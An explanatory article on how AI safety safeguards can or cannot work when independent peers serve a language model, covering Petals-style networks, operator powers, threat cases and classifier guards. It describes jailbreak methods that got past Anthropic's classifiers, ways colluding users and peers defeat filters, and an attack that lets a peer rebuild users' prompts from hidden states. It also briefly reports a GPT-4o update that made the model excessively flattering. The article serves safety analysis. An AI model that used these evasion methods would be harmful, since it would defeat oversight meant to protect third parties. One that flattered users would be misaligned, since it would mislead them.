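# AI safety safeguards when untrusted peers run the model

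## How strangers can serve one language model together

Peer-to-peer inference means running a large language model on computers that belong to many independent people and work together over the internet. "Inference" means using a finished model, as opposed to training one. Usually a single company keeps the model in its own data centers, and users send their questions there. In a peer-to-peer network, volunteers or paid contributors lend their machines, and a user's question goes to one or several of them. The best-known example is Petals, which researchers from several universities, Yandex and Hugging Face released in 2022.

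When a single operator runs a model, it sees every request and can refuse service, so it is the obvious place to put safeguards such as filtering prompts and answers, watching accounts for abuse, and banning people. A peer-to-peer network matters for AI safety because it may have no such operator. Parts of the operator's role may still fall to different participants, depending on who reads the prompt, who picks the machines and who selects the words of the answer.

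### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model then picks one of these tokens, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model runs again for each further token, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

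The numbers that determine the calculation are the model's weights, or parameters. BLOOM, the model that Petals first served, has 176 billion. Most of them sit in a stack of layers with the same design, 70 in BLOOM's case. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The first layer turns these lists into new lists of the same length, the second layer works on the output of the first, and so on up the stack. The list that one layer passes to the next for a given token is a hidden state, also called an activation. In BLOOM it contains 14,336 numbers. After the last layer, a final table converts the hidden state into one score for each of the 250,880 tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities by the formula

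p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A layer needs only the hidden states from the layer before it. It also keeps two lists for each token, the attention keys and values, through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. A machine that holds layers 1 to 10 can therefore do its part without holding layers 11 to 70, and it has little data to send on. At two bytes per number, one of BLOOM's hidden states takes up about 28 kilobytes. But splitting the layers between machines adds waiting time, because any network delay between two machines recurs with each new token. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes the layers as a strict dependency chain in which each layer must finish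 before the next can start, and the whole chain repeats for every token.

People split a model this way because it is too large for one graphics card's memory. BLOOM's weights take up 352 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, while the cheapest card that Petals accepts has 8 gigabytes of memory. Someone with a single card can keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the card layer by layer, which is called offloading. But Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PETALS*, calculated that offloading BLOOM takes at least 5.5 seconds per token even on the best hardware of the time.

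The contributors also need the weights, so these networks serve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, change and, with enough hardware, run. Borzunov and colleagues gave the models' existing open access as a reason to expect no direct harm from Petals. But Petals was built because few people owned enough hardware to run the models, so the ability to run them was less widely available than the weights.

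### One request through Petals

In Petals, a serving peer, which the Petals papers call a server, holds several consecutive layers of the model on its graphics card and runs them for others. A client is the software that sends a request into the network. One computer can do both, but nobody has to serve in order to use the network.

The client first splits the prompt into tokens on the user's machine and looks up their embeddings in a local copy of the embedding table. This table is the only large part of the model the client needs. It stores 14,336 numbers for each of 250,880 tokens, or 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of BLOOM. An ordinary computer with 12 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card can run the client.

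Next the client looks for a chain of serving peers that together hold every layer. Each peer regularly announces which layers it holds and how fast it is in a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' machines instead of on a central server. No one assigns peers to users, so the client measures the network delay to candidate peers, adds the computing time they report for themselves, and picks the chain with the smallest total.

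Peers choose which layers of the model to run. A new peer reads the directory and loads the consecutive layers where the network is slowest. Peers occasionally check whether they should switch layers, and do so if it would raise total throughput by about 20%. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 206 machines in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*. The machines came and went over the day, with as few as 15 to 25 online at the quietest times. The network could always form a complete chain of layers when machines rebalanced, but usually could not when they chose layers at random.

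Once the client has a chain of peers, it sends the embeddings to the first one. Each peer runs its layers on what it receives, and the resulting hidden states go to the next peer. In the basic version, they go through the client. In the faster version, each peer sends them to the client and the next peer at the same time, and the two recipients can compare checksums to make sure they received the same numbers. The last peer's output goes back to the client, which applies the final table, computes the probabilities and samples the next token itself. The client then embeds the new token and sends the embedding down the same chain.

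The peers handle lists of numbers, and only the client works with text. Peers with the first layers can still recover the tokens from the numbers they receive, so this is less private than it seems. The basic protocol also doesn't force a peer to return the right numbers.

During a session, each peer stores the attention keys and values for its own layers, so each step after the first processes only one new token. The client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each peer. If a peer drops out, the client removes it from its list, finds a replacement and resends the stored inputs so the new peer can rebuild the missing keys and values. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, making one transfer in a hundred fail. Their method ran 3.38 steps per second on a 128-token sequence, compared with 0.18 for a system that started over after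 each failure. Removing a failed peer is the only kind of ban in the published algorithm, which gives peers no way to drop a user.

The client can run on a web server instead of the user's own computer. Petals came with a chat website whose server ran the client for visitors, and other developers could build applications on the same server. Visitors to such a site send it their prompts as plain text, and the site samples the answers. To visitors, the site looks much like an ordinary company's chatbot, although strangers' machines do most of the computing.

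Petals also lets users adapt the model. Retraining all of BLOOM's weights would take almost 3 terabytes of graphics memory, so users train a small add-on instead. This may be an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a soft prompt (a few trainable embeddings placed before the input). The client sends training examples through the chain of peers, compares the result with the right answer, and sends the error back through the same peers in reverse order. Each peer computes gradients, which show how changing its inputs would reduce the error, and passes them back. The client uses them to update the add-on, which it alone stores. The peers' own weights never change, so one peer can take part in several people's training jobs at once. With different add-ons, two people can use the same peers and get models that behave differently. Users can publish finished add-ons on Hugging Face, a site for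 sharing models.

### Speed, and what became of the network

At 16-bit precision, BLOOM needs 352 gigabytes of memory, or 44 peers with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each. Compressing the weights to 8 bits cuts that to 22 peers, with almost no loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks, and halves the number of hand-overs per token. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues ran the model on 14 real servers in private homes and university labs across Europe and North America, four of them behind firewalls. It generated 0.83 tokens per second on short sequences, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.18 for offloading.

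Network delay affected speed far more than bandwidth did. In a test with 12 virtual servers, reducing the connection from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second made no difference for short sequences, while raising the round-trip time from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 steps per second. Later versions were faster with smaller models. The project's description, as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and lists models as large as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion.

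Development has since stopped. The newest release in RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* dates from September 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to September 7, 2024. In 2026, SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* rated the project inactive. It is unclear whether the public network, or swarm, still runs. Volunteers can keep running old software for years, but a swarm works only while enough of them are online to cover every layer. Borzunov and colleagues warned from the start that demand might outgrow supply, and they suggested a points system for people who serve. The reward offered in the project's description is a name or link on the swarm's monitoring page.

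No single project has replaced Petals. Researchers have continued this work with *Parallax* (2025), a system for decentralized inference, and with BloomBee. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes BloomBee, which tries to raise throughput over slow connections between unequal machines. The framework of Wang and colleagues goes further than either by assuming from the outset that participants do not trust one another. It does not specify a working protocol, and the draft was set to expire on September 3, 2026. Among installable systems, the closest successor to Petals is MeshLLM, which splits a model by layers only when it has to.

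### Peers that hold the whole model

Petals is an example of layer-split serving. In whole-model serving, each peer holds a complete model and answers requests alone, which avoids the repeated hand-overs between peers. The peer receives the prompt as text, runs all the layers, samples the answer and sends it back, so it has everything an operator would normally have for that request. Designs differ in what they use to match requests with peers.

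In PlanetServe, earlier called *GenTorrent* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the user picks a peer from a signed list, and that peer may forward the request to another. The peer that serves the request can read the prompt unless the network uses an optional mode with trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The published version, *PlanetServe* (2026), reports that forwarding between peers cut response times by more than half in a prototype that ran on rented cloud machines rather than a network of strangers.

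Forwarding requests between peers can slow them down when the network delay is long. Nair and Saini (2026), in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, simulated four peers that each ran the full model. The peer that received a request passed it to whichever peer had already processed the most similar opening text and could reuse that work. With a network delay of 2 milliseconds, forwarding cut the average request time from 0.323 to 0.310 seconds. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the average was 0.785 seconds, since a request that short leaves little time to save. Forwarding also reduces privacy, a subject that Nair and Saini explicitly set aside. To know who has processed what, the peers regularly send each other a record of the token sequences in their memory. Those sequences are the openings of users' prompts, so every peer learns something about requests it never served.

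BeeNet uses a central gateway, a server that receives requests and assigns them to serving peers. According to *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), BeeNet decides which contributors may join, sorts requests by sensitivity before sending them out, and checks some work by running it again. Contributors receive 70% of the income in internal credits after a seven-day confirmation period. This sorting suggests that the gateway, or software in front of it, can read the prompts, although the public documents do not prove it. The party that runs the gateway is much like an operator who rents computing from others. There is little evidence that outsiders do that computing. The paper's 32 trial requests all succeeded, but every response had the same hardware label, so the trial does not show how machines with different owners behave.

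Gaia gives its contributors more freedom. *Trust, but verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where individuals run customized models on their own computers and offer them to the public. The owner of each machine can read what users send and controls the software that samples the replies. Because the models differ between services, the network has to check that each machine runs the model it is supposed to.

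### Groups that pool their own machines

Borzunov and colleagues advised people with sensitive data to use only peers they trusted or to set up a private swarm. MeshLLM, a product that puts this advice into practice, combines the graphics cards of several machines and presents them to the user's programs as one service on the user's own computer. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) lists three ways to handle a request. The user's machine can run the model itself, pass the request to a peer that already has the model loaded, or use a model that the mesh has split by layers across several machines.

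Mesh LLM, developed by the payments company Block, splits a model across machines only as a last resort. According to the project's documentation, *Mesh LLM*, a machine with enough memory always runs the full model. When a conventional model has to be split, the software accepts only machines with a round-trip time below 80 milliseconds, which would rule out many pairs of machines on different continents. In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only a few of many interchangeable parts, called experts, so the software gives each machine the shared part of the model plus some of the experts, and that machine answers alone. Under such rules, splitting a model by layers remains necessary only for the very largest models. Block reports on its engineering blog that it has used the software this way to run models of roughly 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

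MeshLLM's split mode also differs from Petals in which machine handles the text. In the documented version, the machine with the most graphics memory coordinates the others, receives the user's request as ordinary text, and returns the finished answer. A peer therefore does the sampling, which Petals leaves to the user's computer, even though the layers are spread across several machines. Other peers may also see parts of a request. A text-only model that receives an image requests a description from a model elsewhere on the mesh, and a small model that is uncertain can query two others for a second opinion. The user sees a single reply that doesn't show which machines contributed.

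Buzz, Block's workspace software for people and AI agents, builds MeshLLM into an existing community. Iroh, which makes the underlying networking software, explains in *Buzz* that the same membership that lets people read a community's channels also lets their machines share computing power. A central relay keeps the membership list and helps members find each other's machines, but prompts and answers do not pass through it. A member's agent can request a particular model or let the mesh select one.

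In a Buzz community, the peers are colleagues or acquaintances, and someone can remove a member who misbehaves. MeshLLM on its own guarantees neither. It can run as a private mesh that people join with an invitation token, but one standard command connects a new machine to a public mesh, and another lets someone without a graphics card send requests there.

| System | Who can read the prompt | Who picks the peers | Who samples the answer |
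|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | The client; peers with the first layers can reconstruct it | The client | The client |
| PlanetServe | The serving peer, except in the optional protected mode | The user picks the first peer, which may forward the request | The serving peer |
| BeeNet | The serving peer and probably the gateway | The gateway | The serving peer |
| MeshLLM or Buzz, whole model | The machine that runs the model | The mesh software, within the user's choice of model | The machine that runs the model |
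| MeshLLM or Buzz, split by layers | The coordinating machine | The mesh software | The coordinating machine |

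## What a safeguard needs in order to work

A company that hosts a chatbot can block a harmful answer because it reads the answer before the user does, and it can ban someone because it controls the account. In a peer-to-peer network, a safeguard works only if some participant has the necessary powers and wants to use them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an operator's safeguards in four layers. Alignment training teaches the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring detects unusual behavior for staff to investigate and act on. After a public release, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact, according to a summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表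 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment training changes the weights, so any copy of them carries its effects, but the classifiers and investigations depend on OpenAI running the machines.

### The powers an operator has

An operator's safeguards rely on six powers. The most obvious is reading the content, meaning the text of the prompt and the answer. A guard is a classifier that judges a prompt, an answer or a hidden state and can block it. Guards usually need this power, and so do the people who check their verdicts.

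An operator also decides which code runs. A filter that reads prompts achieves little if someone else can delete it. At OpenAI, for example, when staff order a research job to halt, a central system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The most advanced research models also stop if Control Room breaks down. Peers that serve a model share no such infrastructure, and each owner can edit the software on their own machine.

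Tying requests to a person requires an identifier that is harder to replace than a username, such as a payment card or a phone number. OpenAI needs this to enforce the rules in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), under which a ban may extend to someone's other accounts and the company tries to detect new ones. In an open network, one person can easily create many sybil identities, which look like different people to everyone else. Knowing who someone is can also justify giving them more access. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists through its Daybreak program and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind program.

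Some misuse can be detected only by a party that remembers earlier requests, because a message that looks harmless alone can be alarming as part of a series. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this reasoning to covert influence campaigns, for which the company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing the model beforehand. OpenAI's investigators also combine information from several accounts, which helps when one person spreads a project across them.

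Refusing service has an effect only if the user can't get the same service from another provider. A serving peer in Petals could stop answering, but the client would treat the refusal like any other failure and switch to another peer.

The last power is changing or withdrawing the model later. An operator can also hold a model back before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show that a developer loses the power to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI returned users to the previous version. It could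 not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies keep working whatever the developer decides.

Petals could make updates easier but would not make them compulsory. Borzunov and colleagues suggested that peers announce which version of a model they hold and that users pick the version they want. An old version with a serious flaw would then stay available as long as enough peers kept its layers.

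### Which safeguard needs which powers

| Safeguard | Powers it needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts or answers | Reading the content, deciding which code runs, refusing service | Whoever controls the software switches the filter off |
| Abuse monitoring | Reading the content, remembering across requests, tying requests to a person | Requests that look harmless one by one never form a pattern |
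| Rate limit | Tying requests to a person, remembering how many there were, refusing service | The user opens more accounts |
| Ban | Tying requests to a person, remembering the decision, refusing service | The user returns under a new name or goes to another peer |
| Vetted access | Tying requests to a person, refusing everyone else | Anyone can use the restricted model |
| Patch or rollback | Changing or withdrawing the model, deciding which code runs | The old version stays in use |

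A rate limit is the least intrusive of these safeguards because it only requires counting each person's use. A network could do this while hiding every prompt from every peer, provided it can tell people apart. Bans also require telling people apart, along with grounds for banning someone, which usually come from monitoring.

OpenAI's safeguards work in sequence, so a failure at an early step disables the later ones. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior, and decide whether it breaks the rules. If it does, the company can close the account and look for the same person's other accounts, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. If nobody can read the content, the staff have nothing to review, and the power to close accounts is of little use.

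An operator has all six powers because it owns the machines and the accounts. No single party in Petals has all six. The client reads the prompt, runs the sampling code and could easily filter both prompts and answers, but it usually belongs to the user. Serving peers can refuse work, but they have no accounts to consult and no shared memory of what a user did elsewhere. A peer that serves the whole model has nearly all of an operator's powers over a single request, but almost none over the next one if the user sends it to another peer.

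### Four cases for testing a safeguard

How well a safeguard holds up depends on who, if anyone, wants to get around it. The easiest case is an honest but careless user, who may ask for something dangerous without realizing it, believe a wrong answer, or turn to a chatbot in a crisis. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to direct people in distress to local crisis services. Most such users never change the default settings, so a filter protects them even if anyone could switch it off in a minute. Such a filter also works for a business that puts a client on its own server and wants to keep its customers safe.

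A malicious user facing honest peers wants an output that the peers would rather not help produce. Safeguards in the client won't stop the user, who can edit the client. The peers have to enforce the safeguards themselves, and in layer-split serving they would have to judge requests from lists of numbers. They also need a way to warn one another, or a user refused by one peer will just try the next.

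In the reverse case, the peer is malicious and the user is honest. The peer may record the prompt, swap in a cheaper model or change the answer. Borzunov and colleagues named two possible motives: influencing other people's results, and collecting a reward for serving without doing the calculations. Safeguards have a better chance here than in the previous case, because the user wants them to work and will install software, compare peers or pay extra to make sure they do.

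Collusion means that a user and one or more serving peers cooperate to get an output that a safeguard should stop. It is the hardest case because neither side wants the safeguard. Protections among strangers mostly rely on the user checking the peer's computation or the peer checking the user's request. Colluders will skip the check or fake its result. The victim has a reason to object but takes no part in the exchange and may never learn of it. Protection must therefore come from a third party with control over the user or the peer, or from something that neither can alter. The user and the peer may even be one person with two computers, which is hardly different from running the model at home.

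The number of accomplices a user needs depends on how the network divides the work. Suppose it has 110 peers, and 11 of them ignore a rule that the others enforce. If every peer holds the whole model, the user needs to find only one of the 11. If each peer instead holds one of 22 equal parts, as when 8-gigabyte cards serve BLOOM at 8-bit precision, the 11 can cover at most half the parts, and peers that enforce the rule must run the rest. This helps only if those peers can recognize a forbidden request from the hidden states they receive. If only peers with the first layers can do that, the user needs an accomplice only for those layers, or can run them on a graphics card at home.

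A malicious peer threatens the user, while malicious users and collusion threaten third parties. A safeguard can protect against one of these threats and do nothing about the other. For example, a test that a peer ran the right model correctly protects an honest user from fraud, but two colluders could pass the same test while using the correct model to write something dangerous.

### The argument that peer networks add little risk

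Collusion matters less if the people involved could get the same output without a network. Borzunov and colleagues relied on this argument in their ethics statement, noting that people could also reach the models through "APIs or other means". An API here is a hosted service that other programs can send requests to. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Peer networks serve models that anyone can download.
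2. Someone determined to misuse such a model can get the hardware to run it alone.
3. A person who runs the model alone can do without any safeguard.
4. So a peer network gives a determined person nothing they could not already get.

Today's networks normally run models with public weights, though a network whose hardware hid the weights from its peers could serve private models too. How much the public weights matter depends on how good the models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open-weight models with closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a benchmark index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.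 Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. These estimates use different tests, so averaging them would be misleading. Taken loosely, they mean that an operator's safeguards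 keep a given capability out of peer networks for roughly three to seven months after a closed model first has it.

It is unclear how much harm follows once safeguards no longer work. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model whose leak some commentators had expected to be a disaster. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he had seen little public evidence of change. By October 30, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". If open weights turn out to do great harm, even a small amount of additional harm from peer networks would matter.

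The hardware premise is easier to dispute, because peer networks exist to help people who lack the hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest models that Block has run on Mesh LLM need about 2 terabytes of memory, nearly six times as much as BLOOM. Hardly anyone owns a machine with that much graphics memory, but people can use such a model by pooling their machines.

But people can also rent the hardware. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on eight A100 data-center cards and got 4.18 tokens per second, about five times the speed of their real network of 14 servers. A person who rents such a machine controls all the code on it and doesn't have to show prompts to strangers. Serious misuse doesn't require a huge budget either. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed difficult offensive security work for roughly $1,000 a time. Someone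 who can spend that much has little reason to rely on volunteers' machines.

A model run by volunteers is also slow. The Petals project's description gives a top speed of 6 tokens per second. At that speed, a million tokens take almost two days, and an AI agent can use that many on one long task. Running several sessions at once would help. In a test with 12 virtual servers, eight simultaneous clients each ran only about 20% slower than a single client. Still, a public network would need many contributors to compete with a rented machine on long agent tasks.

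Hosted services are easier to use than either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. But hosted services offer less freedom. Borzunov and colleagues complained that those of 2022 did not let researchers look at hidden states or change how the model ran, both of which Petals allows. The host is also an operator, so it can read prompts, close accounts and withdraw a model just as OpenAI can, though it may choose not to. A person whom every host has banned could still turn to a peer network. So hosted services support the argument only while they are lax, because a peer network adds more as they become stricter.

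It is clearer that users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable external filters, and they conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model. Users don't need to do this themselves, since other people have already published thousands of text models altered to remove safeguards.

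The argument is sound for a determined person with some money and technical skill. It is weaker for someone who would misuse a free, easy-to-use model but would not rent a server, learn to set it up, or leave a payment record. Petals was free, and people could use its chat website without installing anything. A modest obstacle can stop this kind of casual misuse, so a filter on a popular website may prevent some harm even though experts can avoid it.

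People can also reuse the argument each time access widens. They can cite downloadable weights to excuse unfiltered hosting, then cite unfiltered hosting to excuse unfiltered peer networks. Each step may add little to the one before, but together they extend access from the few people with data-center hardware to anyone with a laptop.

Even where the argument is sound, it applies only to harm that users do to others. A user who sends a prompt into a swarm, unlike one who runs a downloaded model at home, depends on every machine in the chain. Even with public weights, any of those machines could copy the prompt or return false numbers.

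## Filters on prompts and answers

A serving peer that can copy a user's prompt is a privacy risk, but it could also filter misuse by checking the prompt and refusing to process it. Companies that run their own models have published detailed tests of such filters, which show how well the filters can work under good conditions.

### How an operator's guards work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its basic filter design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as it streams to the user and can stop it partway if it is harmful. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

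The guards are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

Attackers still found two ways past the filters. They could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text, such as a long computer program, so that the prompt guard missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the prompt. These tricks make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that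 attackers could find tricks that weaken the model even less.

Anthropic replaced its pair of guards with a single guard that reads the prompt and the answer together. The company paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five. The testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the new guard. But the new guard needed 50% more computation, so Anthropic put a lighter one in front of it to check everything and pass on only the suspicious cases, about a tenth of the total. The lighter guard refuses nothing itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't annoy users.

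The cheapest guard of all is a probe, a small classifier that works on hidden states the model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s(t) = w · h(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t)))

Here h(t) is the hidden state of token t, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and p(t) is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For each token, Cunningham and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers into one list. Because a single token can produce a stray high score, they averaged s(t) over 16 consecutive tokens during training.

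Cunningham and colleagues also had to deal with training labels that apply to a whole exchange, although the probe has to score it partway through. A dangerous exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that beginning wherever it appears. They therefore weighted each position in proportion to exp(s), where s is the averaged score, so that training concentrates on the positions where the probe's score for harm is highest.

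A probe like this on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate guard, and the system combines the two scores.

| Anthropic's guards | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
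|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard for both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard first, expensive guard for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and guard together for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses only about 1% more computation than an unguarded model. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak. The last three jailbreak rates in the table are based on two, five and one successes, too few to show reliably which of those systems is strongest. Determined experts can do better than paid volunteers. Some who worked outside the bounty program with automated tools found jailbreaks for the third system that worked on all the questions.

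Google has had similar results with probes that detect hacking requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states from one layer in the middle of the model. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a guard, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when they used the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8%. Google now uses such probes in its public products. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and none of their methods did much against attackers who adapted to the probe.

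A probe can also look better in testing than it is in use. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case it should flag above a random case it shouldn't. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922, where 1 is perfect. But an alarm needs a fixed threshold. The probe caught none of the 38 cases it should have flagged at the threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, and thresholds meant to allow 10% produced nearly 20%. The sample was small, slightly below the minimum Gao had set in advance, but the result suggests that installing a ready-made probe with its default threshold is risky.

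### What false refusals cost

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from guards against weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about. Guards refuse far more often where harmful and useful requests look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, a retrained guard reduced these blocks by about 85%, but it still blocked professional work in fields such as virology.

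The same trade-off appeared in cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a guard that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new guard also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company sets its guards to block some requests that are probably fine, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic says its later Fable 5.1 gives fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than the less capable Opus 5.

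Passing a blocked request to a weaker model makes a false refusal less annoying, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic can do this because it runs several models behind one service.

A company can own every machine that runs its model and still have its filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts, which a network of volunteers might not have.

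### Guards on peers that hold the whole model

In whole-model serving, the peer has the prompt and answer as text, along with the hidden states from every layer. Its owner could install any of these guards that fits in the peer's memory. At two bytes per parameter, a guard with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory on the smallest graphics card that Petals accepts. Linear probes on every layer of Gemma 3 27B take up less than half a megabyte in total.

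The peer could also use the model it already runs as its own guard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each answer, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The attention keys and values for the conversation are still in memory, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger guard flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. To block answers this way, a peer would have to hold each one back until the assessment was done. Zhang and colleagues also found that better models give better assessments, so a small open-weight model would probably judge less well than Fable 5.

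Anthropic builds its guards from its own closed models, so peers would have to use other guards. Open-weight guards exist, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and anyone with an open-weight model can train a probe for it. But an open guard is easier to attack, because someone who has downloaded it can test prompts on their own computer, for free and unobserved, until one gets through. Anthropic's red-teamers, by contrast, had to send every attempt through the company's machines, and Anthropic charges users for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

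False refusals would also be harder on users. A peer that holds only one model can't fall back on a weaker one, so a user it wrongly blocks gets no answer from it. That user will then look for a peer that doesn't filter, as a malicious user would.

Filtering by peers is voluntary. Owners might do it out of conscience or fear of legal trouble, but in a network that pays for completed requests, every refusal means lost income. Suppose 30% of whole-model peers filter perfectly and the network sends each request to a random peer. A malicious user gets through on the first try 70% of the time, and within three tries 97% of the time.

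### What peers can read from hidden states

In layer-split serving, a guard for text has nothing to work on unless the peer can turn hidden states back into words.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, measured how well a peer can rebuild other users' prompts from the hidden states it receives. They set up a Petals network on their own server and ran four small models, the largest with 3.8 billion parameters. The attacker was an ordinary peer that held only some of the layers and followed the protocol correctly.

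The attacker recovered more than 90% of the tokens when it could send unlimited requests of its own and had sample text similar to the target prompts. It generally still recovered more than 90% when the sample text came from a different source. In the hardest setting, with few requests and no sample text, it usually recovered more than half. Luo and colleagues consider recovering 40% of the tokens enough to reveal a prompt's main ideas.

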